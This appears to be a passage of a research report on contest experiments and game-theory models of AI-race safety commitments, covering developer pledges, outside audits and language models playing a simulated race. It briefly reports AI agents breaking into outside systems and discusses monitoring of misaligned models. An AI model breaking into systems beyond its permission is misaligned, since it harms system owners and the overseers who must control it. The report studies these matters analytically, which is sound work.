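Deck, Dorobiala and Jindapon (2025), in *Indefinitely repeated contests with incumbency advantage*, gave players an even longer horizon. In their baseline treatment at the University of Alabama, a match continued with probability five-sixths, so players could expect five more rounds, when a truce requires only two. They still spent an average of 334 each competing for a prize of 1,000, a third more than the equilibrium of 250.

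Repetition also gives players practice, which can reduce spending without any cooperation. Chowdhury and Marini re-analysed 30 contest studies and found that people overbid more in contests played once than in repeated ones. The difference was about 45 percent of the equilibrium amount, or 11 units in a contest where the equilibrium is 25. The repeated contests were against changing opponents, who cannot easily collude, so they attribute the difference to inexperience.

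The estimate depends on how the data are analysed. Sheremeta, who first analysed the same studies, found no significant difference between one-shot and repeated contests. The difference became clear only after Chowdhury and Marini accounted for ethnic, linguistic and religious diversity in the countries where the studies took place. There were only five such countries, and the analysis gave small and large studies the same weight.

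A low bid in a contest is hard to interpret, which is one obstacle to a truce. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates has clearly given something up. In a lottery contest for a prize of 100, a bid of 9 is the most profitable reply to a rival who spends 1, and also to a rival who spends 81. A player who sees the rival bid 9 therefore cannot tell whether the rival is offering a truce, exploiting one, or giving up against a bid that seemed too high to match.

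A larger set of choices may also slow learning. Smyth and Rodet (2023), in *Cooperation in indefinite games*, compared the prisoner's dilemma with a game that has three choices instead of two. A longer expected horizon affected cooperation in both games, but in the larger one only after players had gained experience. *Facing the Grim Truth* notes that even in the prisoner's dilemma, a significant proportion of subjects always defect when the continuation probability is high enough to sustain cooperation, forgoing money they could have earned.

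### How some pairs stopped fighting

Some pairs made peace in a game where both players could avoid a contest. In *On the escalation and de-escalation of conflict* (Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues, 2013), each player received a sum of money every round to divide between fighting and producing income. If neither spent anything on fighting, both kept the full sum. Otherwise, a lottery weighted by their spending on fighting decided the winner, who then chose how much of the loser's remaining income to take.

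Suppose each player starts the round with 100. If neither arms, each keeps 100. In equilibrium, each spends half on fighting and the winner takes everything that remains, so each expects 50. A player who spends almost nothing against an unarmed rival ends up with nearly 200. Cheating therefore gains nearly 100 once, but renewed fighting lowers the player's expected payoff by 50 in every later round. This two-to-one ratio is the same as in the lottery contest, so a truce would again require a continuation probability of at least 2/3 if the end were uncertain. But this game had a fixed length of ten rounds, so in theory self-interested players should have fought in all of them.

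The 76 participants played ten rounds against changing opponents and ten with the same partner. Half began with changing opponents and half with a fixed partner. Against changing opponents, players raised their spending on fighting from 52 percent of their money in the first round to about 71 percent in the last, although a player who cares only about money should never spend more than half, whatever the rival does. Players whose chance of winning had been lower than their opponent's tended to spend more in the next round, while those with the higher chance did not cut back. Winners took an average of 98 percent of the loser's income.

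Average spending on fighting fell from 63 percent among strangers to 38 percent among fixed partners. About three-quarters of the fall came from 13 of the 38 pairs, who stayed peaceful for an average of 7.7 rounds. The other 25 pairs had no peaceful rounds and spent about 14 percent less than strangers. Even the successful pairs tended to start fighting again in the last round, when there was no future cooperation to preserve.

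Five of the 13 peaceful pairs held back from the start. The other eight fought first, and then one player spent nothing on fighting while the other still did. The player who spent nothing was certain to lose that round. Peace followed in the next round in 7 of 16 cases when the winner took less than the median share of the loser's income, but in only 1 of 17 when the winner took more.

A winner who takes little may have been willing to make peace anyway, so the low share may have revealed that willingness as well as encouraged the loser. These pairs could communicate more clearly than players in an ordinary contest, because one player could disarm completely and the other could show goodwill by not taking advantage. Lacomba and colleagues suggest that an earlier conflict experiment found little lasting peace between partners because it offered neither a completely peaceful outcome nor a way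 to signal peaceful intentions after a fight.

### Making victory worth less

Lacomba and colleagues also tested whether losers could discourage attacks by destroying what the winner wanted to take. In one version, with 66 participants, the loser saw how much the winner claimed and could then destroy some or all of the remaining income. In the other, with 64 participants, the loser had to decide before seeing the claim.

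| Game | Spent on fighting, changing opponents | Earnings, changing opponents | Peaceful fixed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loser cannot destroy | 63% | 37% | 13 of 38 |
| Loser decides before the claim | 57% | 34% | 10 of 32 |
| Loser decides after the claim | 46% | 47% | 14 of 33 |

The table shows spending and earnings as percentages of the money each player received. Against changing opponents, players spent significantly less on fighting when the loser could respond to the claim, because winners had to moderate their demands or risk getting nothing. They also earned more. When losers had to decide first, the drop in spending was not quite significant, and earnings did not improve. In all three games, spending on fighting still rose from round to round.

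The threat of destruction reduced the reward for winning, but it did not help fixed partners make peace. The share of peaceful pairs did not differ significantly among the three games, and partners were about as likely to make peace whether the loser had destroyed a lot or a little. Peace in these pairs began when one player disarmed, and punishing the winner did not substitute for that step.

### When the winner keeps the advantage

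In every contest above except the Monash arms race, a player who lost a round could start the next on equal terms. A successful strike there crippled the victim for the rest of the game. The economists McBride and Skaperdas developed and tested a model of conflict in which a longer future makes fighting more likely, because a player who wins now does not have to keep arming to maintain peace.

Smith, Houser and colleagues adapted this model in *The Costs of Conflict* for an experiment with 108 students at George Mason University. Two players contested a resource worth 100 in every round. Each could buy up to five weapons at 10 each, saw how many the other had bought, and then chose peace or conflict. If both chose peace, they divided the resource in proportion to their weapons, but they had to pay for those weapons again in every round.

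If either player chose conflict, a lottery weighted by weapons decided a permanent winner. The winner received whatever was left of the resource in every round, the loser received nothing more, and neither had to pay for weapons again. A fight permanently destroyed 10 units of the resource in one treatment, however many weapons the players had, and 10 units per weapon in another.

If each player buys two weapons, these are the expected earnings per player:

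| Expected number of rounds | Peace | Conflict, fixed damage | Conflict, damage grows with weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 25 | 10 |
| 2 | 60 | 70 | 40 |
| 4 | 120 | 160 | 100 |

With fixed damage, peace is better if the game lasts one round, but conflict is better if the players expect two or more. A fight destroys 10 per round, but after the first round it saves the two players 40 per round in weapons. When damage grows with the number of weapons, a fight destroys 40 per round, which cancels the saving, so peace is better however long the game lasts.

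After each round, the students had a 75 percent chance of playing another, so they played four rounds on average. They chose conflict 72.4 percent of the time when damage was fixed and 37.5 percent when it grew with the weapons. The rate of peaceful choices therefore more than doubled, from 27.6 to 62.5 percent. Smith and colleagues describe this as a rise in cooperation of nearly a third, by which they mean percentage points. Either player could start a fight alone, so peace was less common than peaceful choices. If partners chose independently, about 39 percent of pairs made peace when damage grew with the weapons, compared with 8 percent when it was fixed.

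When damage grew with the number of weapons, raising the price of a weapon from 10 to 30 reduced the average number each player bought from 3.0 to 2.0 but increased the share of conflict choices from 37.5 to 55 percent. The higher price made an armed peace more expensive in every round, and fewer weapons made a fight less destructive. However, Smith and colleagues rounded any losses in a match up to zero, which may have encouraged some players to gamble on a fight. When weapons cost 30, players made losses about 30 percent of the time.

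The continuation probability was the same in every treatment, so the experiment does not test whether a longer future causes more fighting. Players also could not retaliate, because their first decision applied to the whole match. The future mattered only because it raised the value of a permanent victory.

### A smaller lead

Even a temporary advantage for the winner can intensify competition. In the second treatment run by Deck and colleagues, the winner of each round carried three-fifths of the lottery tickets they had just bought into the next. Theory predicts that both players should spend more than in the ordinary version before anyone has a lead. Once the contest has settled down, total spending should be slightly lower than in the ordinary version, at about 452 instead of 500, with the leader spending less and the challenger somewhat more.

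Each of the 80 participants played four matches in one of the two treatments. These are the average amounts that a pair spent per round on the prize of 1,000, not counting tickets carried over:

| Stage | No advantage | Winner keeps an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Opening round, first two matches | 664 | 915 |
| Opening round, last two matches | 627 | 1,192 |
| Later rounds, first two matches | 694 | 957 |
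| Later rounds, last two matches | 644 | 1,038 |

The advantage raised spending much more than theory predicts, most of all in the opening round, when both players were competing for the first lead. Players did not correct this with practice. Those without the advantage spent a little less in the last two matches, but those with it spent more, until pairs were spending more than the prize was worth. Deck and colleagues found that carried-over tickets discouraged challengers and that leaders retaliated when challenged.

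Klein and Schmutzler (2021), in *Incentives and Motivation in Dynamic Contests*, found a similar effect when rounds were linked differently. People put in more effort for one large prize that depended partly on past performance than for a series of small prizes, though the difference was smaller than theory predicted.

### When cheating can remove a rival

The 2/3 condition can be extended to cases where cheating brings a lasting advantage. Suppose a player who breaks the truce wins the round and, with probability *q*, eliminates the rival permanently. If the rival is eliminated, the cheat collects *V* in every later round without spending anything. Otherwise, both players go back to competing and earn *V*/4 each per round. Compared with the truce, the cheat now loses an average of only (1 − 3*q*)*V*/4 in each later round.

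| Chance of knocking the rival out | Average loss per later round | Continuation probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | *V*/4 | 0.67 |
| 1 in 6 | *V*/8 | 0.80 |
| 1 in 4 | *V*/16 | 0.89 |
| 1 in 3 or more | None | No probability is high enough |

If the chance is above one in three, cheating also raises the player's expected earnings in every later round, so a longer future makes cheating more tempting. Repetition can therefore sustain restraint only if a player who loses one round is likely to be able to compete in the next. The players who made peace in the experiment by Lacomba and colleagues were likely to be able to do so, because someone who disarmed first could lose that round's income but received the same sum as the rival at the start of the next round.

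## A laboratory race between AI companies

In a technology race, a small lead can last until the finish, so a brief lapse in safety may decide who wins. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) built this feature into the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, where pairs of online participants repeatedly chose between developing a technology safely and developing it faster at the risk of losing everything they had earned.

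Fernández Domingos and Han, whose paper appeared in July 2026, designed the game to represent a race between AI companies. The players read only that they represented companies in a "technological race", with no mention of AI, so any strong feelings they had about AI probably had little effect on the results.

### The rules

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Each choice also earned points straight away:

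| Points for the player choosing | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it had a 20 percent chance of ending, so it lasted nine rounds on average. When it ended, the player who had taken more steps won 100 points, and tied players split the points. The 100 points were worth £2, and each player also received a fixed £2 for taking part.

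A player's risk of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment. Only players who won or tied faced this risk, and a setback wiped out everything they had earned in the race.

Within a single round, Unsafe always earned more, and two Unsafe players earned more than two Safe ones. Only the risk of a setback could make restraint worthwhile. These are a player's expected earnings if both players stick to one choice throughout:

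| Player's choice and rival's choice | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Safe against Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe against Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

At a maximum risk of 10 percent, Unsafe is better whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 percent, the totals form a stag hunt. But players could switch in any round, which made mutual safety much more fragile than it appears from these totals.

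### What one Unsafe move can win

Suppose the race lasts nine rounds and the rival always chooses Safe. A player who chooses Unsafe once and Safe in the other eight rounds finishes with 9.5 steps to the rival's 9. That player wins the whole prize at one ninth of the maximum risk. The figures below are a calculation from the published rules, not results from the experiment:

| Maximum risk | Chance of a setback after one Unsafe move | Expected earnings with one Unsafe move | Expected earnings with none |
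|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% | 109.2 | 59 |
| 60% | 6.7% | 103.0 | 59 |
| 90% | 10% | 99.4 | 59 |

The rival, who committed no violation, gets 8.6 points instead of 59. Even at the highest risk, a single violation raises the violator's expected earnings by more than two thirds.

A rival who sees the violation can restore the tie by answering with one Unsafe move. But from the fifth round on, there is a one-in-five chance that the race will end before the rival can do so, so seeing every move exactly does not protect a Safe player from a violation in the last round.

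A partial truce reduces the temptation to cheat in a lottery contest, but it would not solve the problem here. If both players agree to choose Unsafe three times, the one who chooses it a fourth time still wins everything.

### More risk, much the same behaviour

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through the website Prolific, and 340 of them completed the experiment. After each round, the players saw each other's choice, earnings, steps and accumulated risk.

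The researchers preregistered two main predictions, that players would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that players' attitudes to risk would influence their choices. The data supported neither. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time in both treatments. Their attitudes to risk, measured by which of six gambles they picked, did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

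The researchers added the 10 percent treatment later, after seeing that people behaved differently from what their original model predicted. Players in that treatment chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. Simple comparisons suggest that differences this large from the other two treatments would seldom arise by chance. However, South Africans made up 69 percent of the players in the 10 percent treatment, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent treatment and 43 percent in the 90 percent treatment. Once the researchers controlled for nationality and other characteristics, and allowed for paired players influencing each other, the differences were no longer statistically significant, so the evidence that higher risk made people more careful is weak.

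### Following a rival

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns that might explain the choices. This exploratory analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 people from the second round on. These are the main results of their fullest regression, in which a positive coefficient means that Unsafe was more likely:

| Predictor | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Rival chose Unsafe in the previous round | 0.607 | 0.192 |
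| Each step ahead of the rival | −0.296 | 0.149 |
| Each step ahead, added if the player's own last choice was Unsafe | 0.466 | 0.182 |
| Player chose Unsafe in the first round | 0.217 | 0.116 |
| Player's own last choice was Unsafe | −0.193 | 0.192 |

The clearest predictor of whether a player chose Unsafe was the rival's last move. Among players who had just chosen Safe and were about level with their rival, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe (coefficient 0.607). For example, a player with a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe after a Safe move by the rival would have about a 65 percent chance after an Unsafe one.

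The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. The coefficient of −0.296 applies only when both players have just chosen Safe. It is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the regression omits the player's first move. For a player who has just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the coefficients add up to 0.17, so being ahead goes with slightly more Unsafe play. In a simpler regression with one effect of position for all situations, that effect is close to zero.

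Fernández Domingos and Han attribute the pattern to fear of falling behind. The payoffs may also explain it. A player who is behind earns at least 1.4 extra points a round by choosing Unsafe, and faces no risk unless they catch up. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, a player can even score more by losing on purpose. Against a rival who always chooses Unsafe, a player who starts with Safe and then switches to Unsafe stays half a step behind and keeps 16.6 points over nine rounds. A player who chooses Unsafe every round earns an average of only 6.8.

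The researchers also warn against reading the coefficients as causal effects. Each choice depends on everything that has happened so far in the race, so the regression cannot isolate the effect of the rival's last move. Their preregistered regression allows some pairs to be more inclined to Unsafe play than others. In that regression, the coefficient for the rival's last move falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057), so part of the apparent response to the rival may reflect lasting differences between pairs.

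In all three treatments, players could see every move but could not talk, make agreements or impose penalties. Because visibility never varied, the experiment cannot show whether it made people act more safely or made them more willing to race. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that future experiments study transparency, commitment, monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns. They also note that a setback in their game hurts only the player who took the risk, whereas many real safety failures harm other people.

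### Penalties only for those who pledge

A theoretical model suggests how an agreement might work in such a race. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, used the same round payoffs as the later experiment, but with a prize of 10,000 and a race that takes 100 rounds at the Safe speed. An Unsafe developer moves one and a half times as fast and loses everything with probability *r*. These are the average payoffs per round:

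| Developer's choice | Rival is Safe | Rival is Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 51 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | 152.4 × (1 − *r*) | 77 × (1 − *r*) |

If the risk is below about one third, two Unsafe developers earn more than two Safe ones, because they reach the prize sooner. Above about 78 percent, Safe development tends to spread without any intervention, as developers copy those who do well. Between these levels, two developers would earn more if both were Safe, but Unsafe development tends to spread.

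A penalty on all Unsafe development can help when risk is in the middle range. But at low risk it discourages fast development that would have benefited both developers, and a regulator may not know how high the risk is. Han and colleagues therefore studied penalties that apply only to developers who have pledged to be Safe. The pledge takes effect only if both developers sign, and those who refuse can choose Unsafe without punishment. They call these agreements binding, but a signatory can break one and accept the penalty.

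Five kinds of developer compete in the model:

| Developer | Signs the pledge? | Behaviour | Most common when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open risk-taker | No | Always Unsafe | Risk is low |
| Enforcer | Yes | Safe if the rival signs, otherwise Unsafe; punishes cheats | Risk is in the lower part of the middle range |
| Independent safe developer | No | Always Safe | Risk is high |
| Passive signatory | Yes | Like an enforcer, but leaves punishment to others | Never |
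| Cheat | Yes | Always Unsafe | Never, but survives if punishment is inefficient |

The pledge works in this model largely because enforcers refuse to be Safe alone. When an enforcer meets an open risk-taker, both are Unsafe and each earns 77 × (1 − *r*). When two enforcers meet, each earns 51, less any cost of making the pledge. Ignoring that cost, enforcers do better than open risk-takers when the risk, *r*, exceeds about 34 percent. Mutual safety becomes better for both developers at almost exactly the same point, so the pledge attracts signatories only when it is useful to them.

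The pledge also depends on efficient punishment. In the model, punishment cuts a cheat's speed by 1, from 1.5 to 0.5. If punishing slows the enforcer by 0.3, from 1 to 0.7, the enforcer still wins. If it slows the enforcer by 1 as well, the enforcer stops and the cheat wins. Han and colleagues found that cheats can persist in this second case. Having an outside institution impose the penalty spares the enforcer any loss of speed, and it produced similar overall results.

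In the model, pledges have two advantages over a blanket penalty. When punishment is effective and burdens the punisher little, pledges don't discourage useful risk-taking where the risk is low. When punishment is inefficient, they lead to less Unsafe development in much of the middle range, because risk-takers who refuse to sign gain no advantage over enforcers. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) shows the same pattern across a range of speeds and risks.

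This case for leaving open risk-takers alone rests on a model that counts only the developers' own payoffs and not harm to anyone else. If a failure also injured the public, Unsafe development could be harmful overall at risks well below one third, where hardly anyone in the model signs.

The model also assumes that signatories always detect cheating and punish the right party, which people in experiments with fines did not always do. The developers in the model learn what works by copying others over many races. In a single race towards a new technology, developers would have to estimate the risk before anyone had seen the outcome.

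### Knowing how close a rival is

Checking a pledge requires information about rivals, and some information can make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that each have a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and choose a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. The probability that this AI causes a disaster is 1 minus the team's safety level.

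A high *µ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds another team's success. It runs from 0, for a team that does not care who wins, to 1, for a team that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. For two teams, the paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Enmity and *µ* | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
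|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Enmity 0.5, *µ* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When capabilities are public, the leading team cuts its safety just enough to make it pointless for the second team to compete. Its safety level is its lead divided by the enmity. With an enmity of 1, a team that leads by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2 and has an 80 percent chance of causing a disaster, while a team that leads by 1 or more can be completely safe. The danger therefore arises when teams know that the race is close.

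Teams are safest when they don't know any team's capability, including their own. But if enmity is low and cutting corners matters a great deal, making every team's capability public can be safer than letting each team know only its own, as the last row shows.

These results concern what teams know about capability, not whether they know that a rival is keeping a safety promise. Each team also chooses its safety level only once, so it cannot respond to what a rival does.

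Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found that hidden progress makes restraint harder. Their model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, has two firms that continuously choose how fast to advance and can respond to each other. When the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, they can sustain restraint even when progress is hidden. At intermediate risk, restraint can last only if each firm expects the other to start racing once it discovers a violation.

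Secrecy weakens that threat. Suppose each firm sees the other's new models only after six months, and the agreed pace is half the maximum speed. If one firm secretly goes at full speed, it will have a lead of three months of full-speed work by the time its rival finds out, and it can keep that lead. Fudenberg and Koh show that at intermediate levels of risk, restraint fails if the delay is too long.

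The two models are compatible. Armstrong and colleagues show that learning who is ahead can be dangerous before a single, final choice about safety, while Fudenberg and Koh show that learning a rival has sped up can help when there is still time to respond. An inspection could reveal both who is ahead and who has sped up, just as visible weapon stocks in the Monash experiment showed who was arming and who was weak. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another theoretical model, suggests that the effect of verification may change during a race, slowing the development phase but adding instability near the end.

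### When one firm commits to going slower

In the laboratory race, a player who makes a one-sided commitment to choose Safe loses to a single Unsafe move. Such a commitment works better in the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). There, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people, and each divides limited resources between speed and safety. A firm that convincingly commits to more safety and less speed should lead its rivals to slow down too, and all of them can gain, according to a summary from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work.

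The difference probably comes from the rules. In the laboratory, a player who is half a step ahead is certain to win the whole prize, and a setback hurts only the player who suffers it. In the AGI model, extra speed only improves a firm's chance of winning, and a catastrophe harms every firm, whoever causes it. A firm facing a slower rival therefore has less to gain by rushing but still a lot to lose.

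The shared danger alone does not stop the race. With more competitors, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects a net loss from reaching AGI. If a rival's catastrophe would hurt them anyway, they still have reason to try to win. This makes commitment valuable, but the benefit depends on rivals believing it. The model does not test whether an announcement that a firm could later withdraw would be enough.

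### Language models as players

In August 2026, researchers put AI systems through the same race. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play against copies of themselves under the rules of the human experiment. These are the percentages of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds for people and for six of the seven models:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
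|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The models and people played differently in ways the averages don't show. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent, while people hardly responded to the risk. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but its choices depended little on the rival's last move, which was the best predictor of what people did. People also varied much more from one another than runs of the same model did.

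Pham and colleagues told some models that the company's executive was cautious and others that the executive liked risk. Changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured attitudes to risk were almost unrelated to Unsafe play. Models' behavior in a simulated race may therefore reflect the prompt more than the competition.

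A model can also play without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested this understanding in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is not in the table. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. They did not report the same test for the seven models in the main comparison, so it is unclear how well those models understood the game.

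Like the human experiment, this one left out communication and regulation. The closest test of talk is in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), where four language models played a war game instead of an AI race. Each model played 20 games in each treatment:

| Treatment | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 65% |
| Communication | 42.5% |
| More players | 81.3% |
| Known end after ten periods | 100% |

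Communication prevented war in about 18 of 80 games, but its effect varied by model. GPT-5 Mini accounted for half of the reduction in wars, while the Claude model Sonnet stayed at peace in every game with or without communication. Repeated runs of one model also tend to resemble each other, so 80 games from four models are much weaker evidence than 80 games between different people.

Another reason for caution is that the models seem less willing than people to keep the peace when they know when a game will end. Peace among the models always collapsed in that case, as theory predicts, but about a third of the fixed pairs of people in the ten-round game run by Lacomba and colleagues stayed peaceful for most of it. The two games differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that talk may also affect people and models differently.

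## What the experiments imply for safety commitments among AI developers

Real AI developers can talk, sign agreements and send in inspectors, none of which was possible for players in the laboratory race between AI companies. Developers have made many public promises about safety, but nearly all are non-binding, and outsiders often cannot tell whether a company is keeping them. Non-binding promises have worked very well in some experiments and badly in others. Khan's students hardly ever armed after talking freely, but the Manchester students, who exchanged preset messages, broke most of their mutual promises when they had a reason to lie.

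### What the companies have promised

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an online summit that Britain and South Korea hosted. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. More organisations joined later, according to the British government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a framework for measuring the risks of its models and to hold back models whose severe risks it could not reduce. The companies set their own risk thresholds. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the pledge but said that regulation would have to accompany it, Tech Monitor reported.

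Anyone can check whether a company has published a safety framework, but checking whether the company follows it is much harder. By 2025, the non-profit evaluator METR had counted twelve companies with published frameworks, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An earlier promise gives some reason to doubt that companies will keep these commitments. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. About six months later, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Some of the three may have been slow rather than unwilling.

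On 29 September 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a further agreement with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have a second internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an external auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. None of these layers limits how capable a model may be or how fast a company may advance. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters it was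 only a start.

The most detailed promises are in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Each names dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and describes the safeguards a model needs once it has them. The companies can rewrite these documents, and Anthropic did so in 2026. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained that version 3 of its policy abandoned Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk (reproduced in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists further changes since the previous report, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons.

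California's SB 53 adds a legal penalty by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic responded with a separate "frontier compliance framework", which Calvin says has no binding rules on how the company uses models internally. Even if the state detected every violation, a $1 million fine would outweigh only gains smaller than that. The fine is also small compared with the company's potential value. Basu cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Lawsuits and bad publicity could cost a company far more than the fine, though.

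### Clauses for when a rival moves ahead

Some frameworks let a company relax its safeguards if its rivals have weaker ones. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of some protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection.

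Conditional restraint, which makes these clauses look like loopholes, also makes agreements hold in many of the games. In the pledge model by Han and colleagues, the successful developers are safe only with partners who have also signed. A truce in a repeated contest lasts because each player would go back to competing if the other did. An unconditional promise to be safe is worse for the company that makes it than a conditional one, at least under the rules of the laboratory race, where a single Unsafe move could beat a player who always chose Safe.

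The clauses are nevertheless riskier than the strategies in those models. Players in the repeated contests saw exactly what their rival had spent, but an AI company would have to judge a rival's safeguards from outside and would benefit from judging them inadequate. OpenAI's promise to confirm the facts before relaxing its safeguards resembles the second inspection that makes retaliation fairer, except that OpenAI would carry out the inspection itself. None of the three clauses includes a procedure for restoring safeguards later. If one company relaxes its safeguards by mistake, a rival with a similar clause could use that as a reason to relax its own.

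Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a company can also improve its rivals' behaviour by adopting responsible practices first. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He claims that rivals then become much more interested in that practice, especially when the company setting the example is in the lead. If he is right, restraint helps a company attract staff and customers, a benefit the laboratory games leave out, and may be worthwhile even when rivals do not reciprocate. However, the evidence is his own account, and believing that only leaders have influence also gives a safety-minded company a reason to race.

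### How the promises compare with the tested features

| Feature | Seoul commitments | Company frameworks | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit content | Each company sets its own thresholds | Named thresholds and safeguards, which the company can revise | Four layers of control, but no limit on capability or speed |
| Communication between rivals | At summits | None needed | Regular meetings |
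| Compliance that others can see | Publishing a framework, but mostly not keeping to it | Partly, through public risk reports | Little, unless companies publish their audits |
| Outside verification | No appointed inspector | Anthropic has let outsiders review its reports | An external auditor for each company |
| Penalty | None | Fines in California for breaking a published framework | None |
| Repeated dealings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
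| Restraint pays if others hold back | Unknown | Unknown, though some companies may relax if others do not hold back | Hardly tested, because the accord asks for checks and not for slower progress |

The Seoul commitments most resemble pledge and review, which did not significantly raise contributions in the Magdeburg experiment. The accord adds regular meetings, which is encouraging because talking before every round worked well in the resource experiments by Ostrom and colleagues. But those players knew what counted as cheating because they could agree on an exact number of tokens, and executives who meet to discuss "best practices" have no comparable number.

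The last row of the table matters most because it determines whether the companies are in a stag hunt, where reassurance can be enough, or a prisoner's dilemma, where it is not. Some of their behaviour suggests a stag hunt. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably when Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026.

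A company's public support for a slowdown is weak evidence that it will slow down, for the reason Aumann gave. Every company gains if its rivals slow down, whether or not it intends to do so itself. Karpf also points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei made his proposal. A freeze suits the leader best, so the other companies may want something in return, as the weaker players in a contest between unequal rivals would.

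### What outside reviewers learned

Anthropic has let METR see evidence that it withholds from the public. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read the internal version of the company's August 2026 risk report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the company's safeguards or training. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A rival or regulator who read only the public version would have got too favourable a picture of the safeguards.

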